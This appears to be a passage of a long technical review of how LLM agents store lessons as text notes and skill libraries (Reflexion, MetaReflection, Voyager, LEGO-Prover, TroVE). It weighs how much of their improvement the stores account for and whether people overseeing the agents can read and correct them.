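# Reflection notes and lesson libraries in LLM agents as readable records of learned judgment

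## How agents store lessons, and how to judge the stores

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in steps, through tools or inside an environment such as a web browser or a game, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Some agents improve with practice, without any change to the model's weights, by writing short lessons about past attempts, storing them in a file or library, and reading them when they start a new task. Reflexion and Voyager did this in 2023, followed by ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE. AI research agents and commercial products now keep similar notes.

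The value of such notes depends on how much of the agent's improvement comes from them and whether a person can find out what the agent has learned by reading them.

### Why an agent starts from nothing

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context window, the text it can process at once. Most deployed agents run on a frozen model, whose weights do not change while the agent gathers experience. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that builds its own skill library, attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant retraining.

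*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the context window to human short-term memory. The window empties when the task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. The agent then has no record of which tool outputs it trusted or which sub-goals it abandoned. In long coding projects, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (quoted in VentureBeat).

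Anything the agent is to keep must go into a store outside the model. According to a Chinese-language summary by 机器之心, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes changes to the weights, whatever the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises older turns so that the same job can continue in a fresh context window. By this definition, a lesson store must persist after the session ends.

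### The loop

The agent first attempts a task. The full record of the attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, is a trajectory.

Something then has to determine whether the attempt succeeded. In a game the score does this, and in programming a test suite can. Elsewhere the judgment comes from a person, another model, or the agent itself. Self-grading is risky. Ding and colleagues describe a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent that grades its own trajectories fills its memory with conclusions that agree with one another but are wrong. Research is hard to judge because no test suite grades the choice of a hypothesis.

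With the trajectory and the verdict in its context window, the model writes a lesson, a short statement meant to guide later attempts. The lesson may draw on one trajectory or compare several. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different stages of development, because a correction to one attempt tends to stay tied to that task, while a rule drawn from many attempts can apply to tasks the agent has never seen. Either way, the agent must choose what to remember before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out.

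The simplest systems append each new lesson to a list. Others add consolidation, in which a model merges or rewrites stored experience into fewer, more general lessons. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says this step can combine redundant entries, resolve conflicts and discard entries of little use. Consolidation can also erase earlier text.

When the next task arrives, retrieval chooses which entries the agent sees. A common method scores each entry on recency, relevance and importance, and takes the entries with the highest weighted sum. Retrieval can miss useful lessons. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked only six memory entries before it saw the task. The right rule reached the agent on 40 of the 154 occasions when the store contained it.

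Then the agent tries again, with the retrieved text in front of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, put the whole arrangement in one line:

$$y = \pi_\theta\big([x;\ M^{\text{raw}}(x);\ M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $M^{\text{raw}}(x)$ is the set of stored trajectories retrieved for it, which no model has distilled, and $M^{\text{cond}}(x)$ is the set of retrieved lessons. The square brackets join all three into one input, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ is its output. The weights stay fixed over time, so whatever the agent carries over from earlier tasks has to pass through the two $M$ terms, and anyone who can edit those terms can change what the agent does.

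### Raw experience, lessons and skills

A lesson store can also hold skills, which are reusable procedures written as programs or instructions. A case from chemistry shows how one mistake can pass through all three forms. *Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry whose tasks include docking, the calculation of how one molecule fits against another. The docking program's score includes a penalty for breaking assumed contacts. Comparing runs requires subtracting 0.1 times that penalty from the score. The agent once subtracted the whole penalty and reported a score of −157.3 instead of the correct −128.08.

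The log of that session is raw experience. After three such misreports, the store held a single lesson, an entry with the explicit formula and some checks on the result. The agent's written procedure for the docking program then gained a section based on that entry, with the instruction to read the weight from the settings file and never assume a default. That procedure is a skill, which the agent loads only when a task needs it.

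Each form has a drawback. Raw experience preserves details that nobody has yet recognised as important, but it takes up a lot of the context window, and a person would have to read through many logs to guess what the agent learned from them. A lesson is short and explicit, but it leaves out detail. A skill is the closest of the three to action. If it is a program, someone can run it to see whether it works, though Ding and colleagues warn that a skill that was correct when stored can become wrong as the environment changes, and by then the agent is executing it.

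### Text or weights

An alternative to storing lessons as text is to train the model further on its own experience. The knowledge then takes up no room in the context window and needs no retrieval. Hu and colleagues also think weights are better suited to broad patterns that apply across many contexts.

Lessons stored in a model's weights are hard to inspect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of where in the weights a user's birthday is stored, and adds that techniques for removing a fact are still immature and that each new fact requires more training. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, finds that memory inside the model is often less transparent and harder to edit safely. Ding and colleagues add that a change to the weights leaves no record of what it overwrote.

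This is why text appeals to people who must oversee an agent's research judgment, meaning its sense of which experiment to run next, which result to distrust, and when to give up on an idea. They can read a note before the agent acts on it, correct it without retraining anything, and restore an earlier version if the correction was a mistake. In Magnolia, for example, lessons are plain text files under Git, a version-control system, and a human decides which of them become standing rules for every project. When one entry contained an outdated setting, the agent reproduced it. The error stopped once the researchers corrected the entry, with no change to the agent or the model. Commercial products offer similar controls. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files with a log of which agent and session each one came from, and developers can roll a file back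 or redact its history.

Rollback is rare and limited, though. Ding and colleagues call external memory reversible "in principle", but only 27 of the 435 works they coded offer any rollback mechanism. That count groups together restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect on the outside world, and the last of these is rarer still. Restoring an old note doesn't reverse decisions the agent has already made based on the bad one, or fix summaries that a model has since derived from the bad note.

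### The store's share of the gain

An agent with a lesson store usually does better on its fifth try than on its first, but agents often improve this way without a store. The store's contribution is therefore the part of the improvement that disappears when someone removes the store and keeps the number of attempts and the amount of computing the same.

In an invented example, an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks on its first attempt. With five tries at each task, it solves 60% without notes and 70% with notes that carry over from one try to the next. The notes therefore account for 10 of the 30 points gained, or one third. The other 20 come from retrying, because an agent whose output varies will sometimes find the answer on a later try.

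If the agent with notes had reached only 55%, the notes would have done harm. A plain before-and-after comparison would have hidden this, because 55% is still higher than 40%. The share is also unreliable when the total gain is small. A third of a 3-point gain is one point, which could easily disappear in a second run of the experiment.

Equal computing is harder to arrange. Writing and rereading notes takes computing that the agent without notes could use for a sixth try. If that try raised its score to 63%, the gain from the notes would be 7 points instead of 10.

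Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical one that starts each task with its memory wiped. That is the right test of whether memory helps at all, but to test whether distilling experience into lessons helps, the comparison agent should keep its raw experience. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leaving recent history in the context window beat several purpose-built memory systems. In the invented example, if an agent with only transcripts of its earlier tries reached 69%, keeping experience would account for 9 points of the gain and turning it into lessons for only 1.

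Jiang and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind on four tasks from their own projects, using two language models. On a ten-item check of docking settings, the runs without memory scored 1, 4, 4 and 4, and all four runs with memory scored 10. Runs without a memory system also scored 10 when the researchers pasted the decisive facts directly into the prompt. The agents without memory therefore reasoned well enough but lacked the necessary knowledge. Because the answer keys came from the store itself, the test measures whether an agent can recover conventions that its project had already settled. It does not measure how much the notes would improve the agent's judgment on a new problem.

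### Three meanings of "readable"

When people call a lesson store readable, they may mean only that a person can follow the text. Notes in ordinary language easily meet this standard, unlike lists of numbers, but a store becomes harder to read as it grows. Jiang and colleagues chose plain files because they assumed a research project would produce hundreds of entries, not millions, and one docking campaign did leave 466 in its main store, 381 of them still provisional. A patient chemist could read all 466 entries but might still not know what the agent had learned.

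In a second sense, a note is readable if its text states what the agent learned. A clear note can fail this test by being vague, drawing the wrong lesson from a trajectory, or leaving something out. The Magnolia entry for one docking protocol never mentioned that the random seed should stay fixed, and both runs of one model missed that item. Notes can also fail when one model uses another's. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on frozen agents that learn from feedback after deployment, cites MemCollab's finding that one model's memory can push another model below the score it gets with no memory, because the notes contain the first model's stylistic shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task. This doesn't always happen, since two other systems in the same paper produced skills that remained useful to other models. When it does, the notes work partly through features that a human reader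 would not recognise as lessons.

Finally, "readable" can mean that the text drives the agent's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues call this faithfulness, and say an agent relies on an experience if changing the experience's content changes how the agent acts. In their experiments, agents were often not faithful in this sense to lessons distilled from experience. Magnolia's agent followed a written entry in one case and missed a project standard in another. It used its outdated docking entry until the researchers fixed it, but it also once submitted a batch of jobs without the memory allocation that the project had made standard one day earlier, and lost them all within minutes.

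An overseer needs all three. If a note's text does not drive the agent's behaviour, correcting the note, however clearly it is written, will not change what the agent does. The share calculation cannot detect this problem because it only measures the effect of removing the store. Suppose an agent performs worse without its notes but equally well when they are replaced with notes about an unrelated task. The store then accounts for a share of the gain, but reading it does not explain why the agent improved.

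## Reflexion: notes for retrying the same task

Most agents that write lessons from their own failures derive from the design in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Shinn and colleagues had an agent attempt a task, write a short note on why it had failed, and try the same task again with the note in its context window. They called this verbal reinforcement learning because the note replaces the weight update in ordinary reinforcement learning.

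### Actor, evaluator and buffer

Reflexion has three components. The actor is a language model that attempts the task, producing a trajectory $\tau_t$ on trial $t$. The evaluator $M_e$ turns the trajectory into a score $r_t$, often just success or failure. The self-reflection model $M_{sr}$, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note $sr_t$, which joins the buffer $mem$:

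$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem), \qquad mem \leftarrow mem \cup \{sr_t\}$$

The actor then starts the task over with the buffer in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. The buffer held only the last three notes for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming, because context windows were small at the time.

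The method for judging an attempt depends on the task. ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, reports only whether a task is complete. The researchers therefore had the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model as the judge. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them.

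### A mug and a desk lamp

One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, which also held a lamp. It picked up the mug and tried to go to desk 1, but nothing happened, presumably because it was already there. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp. The agent still wrote that it had found a desk lamp, tried twice to switch it on, and failed the task.

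The agent wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. On the second trial, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp, finishing the task in three actions.

The retry worked, but the diagnosis in the note looks wrong. The agent took the mug first in the successful trial too, so the order of the search was not the problem. The agent's mistake was imagining a lamp on desk 2, which the note doesn't mention. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which the agent could also have found in the raw transcript of its first attempt.

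### The 2023 results

On ALFWorld, with GPT-3 as the model, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The comparison agent could also retry after each failure, but without notes. It stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, and Reflexion beat it by 22 percentage points. Because both agents could retry, a large share of the gain can be credited to the notes.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4 with a search tool improved from 39% to 51% by retrying with notes. Agents that retried without notes did not correct any of their wrong answers. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether written reflections help more than raw experience alone, using a version of the task where the agent receives the relevant passages. Agents that saw their previous trajectory and a written reflection scored 8 points higher than agents that saw only the trajectory.

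The best-known figure comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, where GPT-4 solved 80.1% and Reflexion 91.0%. The baseline had a single try, so this difference mixes the notes with the tests and the extra attempts. An ablation on 50 hard problems, translated into the programming language Rust, took the mixture apart:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 60% |
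| Tests and retries, no note | 60% |
| Notes and retries, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, notes and retries | 68% |

On this evidence, the notes account for the whole gain, though the gain of 8 points amounts to four of the 50 problems. Without tests, the agent could not detect when its program was already correct, and it broke working code.

Reflexion did not always improve results. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for plain GPT-4, because the agent's own tests were unreliable. Programs that passed them were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

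### Retrying without the notes

*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model using Reflexion went from 66.1% on ALFWorld after one attempt to 80.7% after three, with no retry control. Some of that rise would have come anyway. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

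$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent has a probability $p = 0.3$ of success on each independent try, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A note is useful only if it raises $p$ on the remaining tries, and a misleading note can lower it.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion on HumanEval with an April 2024 version of GPT-4 and compared it with simple baselines. Their retry baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. A "warming" variant also raised the temperature on later tries, which makes the output vary more.

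| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Reflexion cost the most and did worse than a single try. This weakens the 91% headline, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. The retry agent checked its work against tests that came with the problem, while Reflexion used tests it had written itself, so the gap could come from the quality of the tests. The limits on iterations also differed. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection helps with code, and said it might on harder problems.

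In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code models up to eight retries on 378 Python problems and compared two ways of retrying, with the same tests and number of attempts for each. In the first, the model sampled again from the original prompt. In the second, it saw its failed program and the test output, and diagnosed the failure in prose before rewriting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resampling solved 74.9% of the problems and reflection solved 68.8%, while reflection used more than five times as many output tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied.

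Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for models that started fresh. Reflection weakened this effect but did not remove it. The failed code therefore seems to do more harm than the note, although Reflexion's programming agent receives both. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that varied first attempts mattered more than varied repairs.

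*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which gave three models up to six trials per task on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page exercises. The agents with and without notes shared the same first attempt, so any difference between them arose afterwards.

| Tasks and model | Retry without notes | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
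| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

On both sets of tasks, notes helped two models and hurt the third. The largest gain, 16 points, came on WebShop, where the original Reflexion had failed, so results from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The comparison kept the number of trials equal, but not the amount of computing.

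Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on two of the original task sets. On ALFWorld, the agent failed 58 of 134 tasks on its first trial. It later recovered 26 of them with notes and 24 without, so the notes account for 2 of the 26 recovered tasks, far fewer than the 2023 comparison suggested. On HotpotQA, the agent improved from 36% to 50% by retrying without notes, and finished at 49% with them. Retries without notes recovered 14 questions, compared with none in 2023.

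Notes and plain retries solved similar numbers of ALFWorld tasks, but not all the same ones. Notes solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed and missed 13 that plain retries solved. The best schedule withheld the notes at random on a quarter of the later trials and reached 81.3%, compared with 76.1% for notes every time. When a note is wrong, the agent works from the same mistaken explanation on every remaining trial, and an occasional trial without notes lets it try another approach. However, the margin of error on the 5-point difference includes zero.

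### When nothing signals failure

In the HotpotQA experiments, the agent retried only when its answer was wrong, because the evaluator had the answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 with and without the key, using the same 100 questions and the same prompts but no search tool. When the key was used to decide when to stop, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When the model had to judge for itself whether to change its answer, accuracy stayed at 49% after one round of review and fell to 43% after two.

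The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $w$ the rate at which review repairs wrong answers, and $c$ the rate at which it spoils right ones. Accuracy after review is

$$a' = a(1-c) + (1-a)w$$

With an answer key, the model retries only the answers marked wrong, so $c$, the share of correct answers that review makes wrong, is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Without the key, review raises accuracy only if $w/c > a/(1-a)$, where $w$ is the share of wrong answers that review corrects and $a$ is the starting accuracy. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so $w$ had to be more than 21 times $c$. Its accuracy fell to 89.0% after two rounds of review.

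Huang and colleagues did not test whether retrying with the answer key but without notes would have produced the same 10-point gain on HotpotQA. Their result is therefore about the verdict on each attempt. Without a reliable verdict, an agent doesn't know which attempts need a note. It isn't clear that later models have overcome this problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares first and second passes by language models and by people on three tasks. The people improved on all three, but no model improved consistently. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model tested, gained 0.6% on one of the two more objective tasks and lost 3.0% on the other.

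A verdict can also be correct but uninformative. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand. Every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens", the same message the game gives for an impossible action. The agent could not tell whether its hand was full or the object could not be taken, and its incorrect reflection persisted across attempts.

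Even when the rules are explicit and a model knows its attempt failed, it can write plausible advice on avoiding a fault and then commit it again. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions that met stated criteria, then to explain any failures and try again. Among second attempts that also failed, about 84% broke the same rule as before when the model had written advice first, compared with 89% when it simply retried.

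### Where notes still beat retries

Notes work best when the feedback identifies the defect. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to write programs that solve large optimisation problems by a prescribed method, splitting each problem into a master problem and subproblems. Each program had to run, return a good solution, and pass a code audit by another language model. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One retry with a reflection solved 94 of these, while one fresh retry without one solved 67. By the tenth attempt, the gap had narrowed to 117 solved with reflections and 110 without.

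Success on the next attempt depended heavily on the type of failure. After the auditor explained what was wrong with the method, the next attempt with a reflection met every requirement in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent learned only that its solution was not good enough, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

In one of these problems, Claude Sonnet 5 had to write a program that cut stock material with as little waste as possible. The program found a solution using 87 pieces and labelled it optimal, though it had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated. The auditor rejected the label as unproven. After a reflection on that verdict, the next program again used 87 pieces, but it labelled the solution optimal only if the result matched a calculated lower bound. Without reflection, the model made the same unsupported claim in all ten attempts. $p$ in the retry formula was close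 to zero, so more tries would not help.

Much of the early advantage comes from this one fault in one model. If the unproven claims count as passes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 cases to 8. The agents with reflections also received their previous code and, through the diagnosis, the auditor's explanation, while the fresh retries received neither. Cheng and colleagues therefore cannot say how much the written note added to the feedback it was based on.

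Notes may also save attempts without changing the final result. *REFLEX* (2026) tests this on Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that the agent must learn to swing upwards, giving each version of the agent the same number of model calls. All versions ended with almost the same score. The agent reached the target after an average of 5.5 calls when a critic model advised it using accurate evidence about the arm's behaviour, 10.3 without a critic, and 14.7 when the researchers shuffled the critic's evidence. Each version had only ten runs and the margins of error are wide, but the order is what one would expect if the content of the advice matters.

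Reflexion's benefit varies sharply across simulated science experiments. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) found in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* that Reflexion, with up to four rounds per task, raised GPT-4o's average score from 36.0 to 45.3. The score rose from 43.1 to 100 on one friction experiment but fell from 55.6 to 24.7 on one electrical task. The study had no control that retried tasks without reflection, so the extra rounds may account for some of the gains, though the losses occurred despite them.

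### What a reader can learn from the notes

Reflexion's notes are easy to read. A recent version of the prompt, in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), limits each note to five sentences, written for use in the next attempt at the same task. Shinn and colleagues hoped people could monitor such notes to check an agent's intentions before it used a tool.

A note in plain language can still be wrong. In one of the paper's HotpotQA examples, the agent had to name the role that an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, and gave his role, which was wrong because he was not in the film. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had just done. It later succeeded by looking up Sam Kelly, who was in both the film and the sitcom, so anyone who read only the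 note would misunderstand why it succeeded.

Accurate notes can still be too specific to help with other tasks. "Go to desk 1" is useful only in one room of one game. The agent keeps up to three such notes while it works on a task and does not carry them to the next, so it doesn't build up knowledge across tasks. A person could read every note from all 134 ALFWorld tasks in an afternoon, but would have to work out any general lessons alone.

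### MetaReflection: from notes to instructions

Later systems had the model do that generalising. ExpeL, for example, carries lessons across tasks in a list of rules that the model edits by vote. *METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) took a particularly direct route from Reflexion's notes to general instructions.

The agent works through a set of training tasks in batches of four and writes a Reflexion-style note on each failure. A language model is then prompted to merge the notes into one list of instructions, leaving out anything specific to a single case. The system tests the revised list on the current batch and a small sample of other tasks, and restores the old list if the new one does no better. After training, the list stays fixed and the agent uses it on tasks it has never seen.

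In one HotpotQA run, the agent had learned to include a person's profession when searching for them. A later failure produced a note about adding the release date when searching for a film. The model could keep these as two instructions or merge them into one about adding contextual details when searching for any entity. The merged rule covers more cases but is less specific, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it may be too vague for a weaker model to apply. This is one reason for the test and the option of going back.

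On HotpotQA with a search tool, the instructions raised GPT-4's score from 19.6% to 35.0%. Both agents had one attempt per question, so retries at test time cannot explain the difference. The choice of questions may explain some of it, because the researchers picked questions that the agent consistently failed and discarded those it still could not answer after up to three rounds of reflection. This lowers the baseline and favours a method built on reflection.

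PromptAgent also rewrites an agent's instructions in response to errors, so comparing it with MetaReflection shows more clearly what the reflections add. When the agent received the relevant passages along with the question, MetaReflection scored 55.0% and PromptAgent 51.8%, against 43.7% for GPT-4 with neither. Most of the improvement therefore came from having learned instructions at all, and about 3 points came from MetaReflection's way of learning them.

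The gap was wider, 90.2% against 84.2%, in a search for security flaws in cloud configuration files. The instructions for that task named the setting that shows whether a resource is locked. A security engineer could read that line, check it against the documentation and use it on files the agent had never seen.

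## Voyager: a library of programs written by the agent

An agent following MetaReflection's instructions must still work out each action itself. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that saves the actions too, as programs that later programs can call. The agent plays Minecraft, where players gather materials and turn them into tools. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so a library of reusable programs should be especially useful.

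In Voyager, GPT-4 reads a text summary of the character's belongings and surroundings instead of seeing the screen, and writes JavaScript to control the character. The researchers supplied basic commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and the agent combines them into longer programs.

### From a proposed task to a saved program

GPT-4 also chooses the tasks. It receives the character's state and a list of the tasks the agent has completed or failed, with an instruction to propose a next task that is new but not too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum. The curriculum avoids building tasks because the agent cannot see the result to confirm it.

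For each task, GPT-4 writes a program and the agent runs it. The game reports problems, such as the character needing two more planks, and the JavaScript interpreter reports errors in the code. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, then checks the character's state to decide whether the task is complete, and suggests a correction if it is not. GPT-4 uses this feedback to repair the program. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on, though it may try the task again later.

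If the critic accepts the result, the agent saves the program. A program therefore has to work only once to enter the library. The critic can also be wrong, and sometimes failed to recognise a piece of string as evidence that the character had killed a spider.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of each saved program in at most six sentences. Voyager stores the program under an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. For each new task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to solve it, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. GPT-4 receives their code and can call them in the next program it writes.

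### A wooden pickaxe and what it is for

The worked examples in Voyager's prompts show these stages for one skill, crafting a wooden pickaxe, though they aren't taken from a single run. After the first attempt, the character has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic marks the task as failed, notes that the materials were sufficient, and advises using three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. That advice goes into the prompt for the next round. Once the character has a pickaxe, the agent can save the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

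A later skill, `mineCobblestone`, starts by checking whether the character has a wooden pickaxe. If not, it calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` and checks again. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone, and mines eight blocks. GPT-4 did not have to generate the pickaxe-crafting steps again, and any future program that needs cobblestone can call `mineCobblestone` the same way.

### How much the library adds

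Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Those agents were Reflexion, ReAct (which alternates reasoning and action) and AutoGPT (which splits a goal into subgoals). None of them had Voyager's curriculum or its library, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. Testing Voyager without its library gives better evidence of the library's effect. The table shows the average number of rounds, over three runs, that each agent needed to make its first tool of each material.

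| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager reached iron tools 114 rounds sooner than AutoGPT, and the library accounts for only 8 of those rounds. Even that difference is uncertain, because the results varied by 11 rounds without the library and 7 with it. The library may matter more for diamond tools, but only one successful run supports this.

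Other parts of the design had larger effects. Replacing the curriculum with a random order of tasks cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the self-check cut it by 73%. Without the library, the agent kept pace at first and then tended to stop finding new items. This is consistent with stored skills helping mainly with long tasks that depend on many earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues also moved the agents, with no belongings, to a new world and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds. They gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT as well. Each cell shows the number of successful attempts and the average number of rounds the successful attempts took.

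| Task | Voyager without library | Voyager | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (19) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (39) |
| Golden sword | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (18) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (30) |
| Lava bucket | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (21) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 3 of 3 (26) | 3 of 3 (18) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |

AutoGPT's four successes are good evidence that the programs are useful on their own, since nothing else about that agent changed. But both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test doesn't show whether the library would help a different model.

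Voyager succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts without its library, far more than AutoGPT did with Voyager's library. GPT-4 split the tasks into subgoals for both agents in this test, so the curriculum cannot explain the gap. The main remaining difference is the self-check. AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete whenever its program ran without an error, while Voyager's critic checked what the character had.

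For Voyager itself, the library raised the number of successes by one and cut the average number of rounds from about 30 to 19. This comparison leaves out the play that built the library. If that took the full 160 rounds, the agent would need to use the library on about 15 such tasks to save as many rounds as it took to build. Wang and colleagues also did not test a version that kept raw experience, so the gain from distilling it into code is unknown.

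### Counting how often agents reuse what they store

A stored program can save work only if later solutions use it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often this reuse happens in two systems that solve mathematics problems, but they did not test Voyager. LEGO-Prover writes proofs that the program Isabelle checks step by step, and it stores lemmas, which are small proven results that later proofs could use. TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs, and it stores helper functions.

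Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked whether LEGO-Prover reused the lemmas it had learned, counting a lemma as reused if it appeared in more than one solution. They searched for the exact text of each lemma and then for its name alone, in case the model had edited the rest. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 were in the prompt when the system solved a problem. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. The search by name found six in two solutions and none in three.

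TroVE ended with 15 functions after 3,201 test questions. Correct answers reused two of them, a check for prime numbers (twice) and a check for perfect squares (once).

Both systems had nevertheless reported higher accuracy than simpler methods. To find out why, the researchers gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each problem, so that nothing could carry over between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The researchers suggest that most of the gain comes from self-correction, because LEGO-Prover keeps returning to lemmas it has failed to prove.

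TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. Five of the attempts use the library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced those five with attempts that didn't use it, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. The repeated attempts and the vote explain TroVE's gains better than the library does.

A model might still adapt an old lemma without copying it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this looser kind of reuse. For a lemma of $N$ words, let $d$ be the smallest number of words that someone would have to delete or replace before the lemma appeared, in order, within a proof. The score is

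$$\frac{d}{N}$$

which is 0 for a complete copy and 1 when nothing matches. By this measure, LEGO-Prover did make use of the lemmas in its prompt. But those lemmas were no more likely than others to resemble parts of two different proofs. The system was writing lemmas for one problem at a time.

The same study shows why comparing methods at an equal number of attempts can be misleading. One LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as one by a simpler method that keeps no library, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. With 50 attempts each on a fifth of the test problems, GPT-4o solved 29.3% with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with the simpler method. Within the simpler method's budget, LEGO-Prover could make only nine attempts and solved 23.8%.

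These results don't carry over directly to Minecraft. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide, whereas Minecraft's tools depend on one another by design. Voyager's `mineCobblestone`, for example, calls an earlier skill. But Wang and colleagues measured what Voyager achieved, not how often its programs called one another, and they counted rounds of prompting rather than computation. Reuse in Voyager is plausible, but nobody has measured it as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did for LEGO-Prover.

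### Skills from people and skills from models

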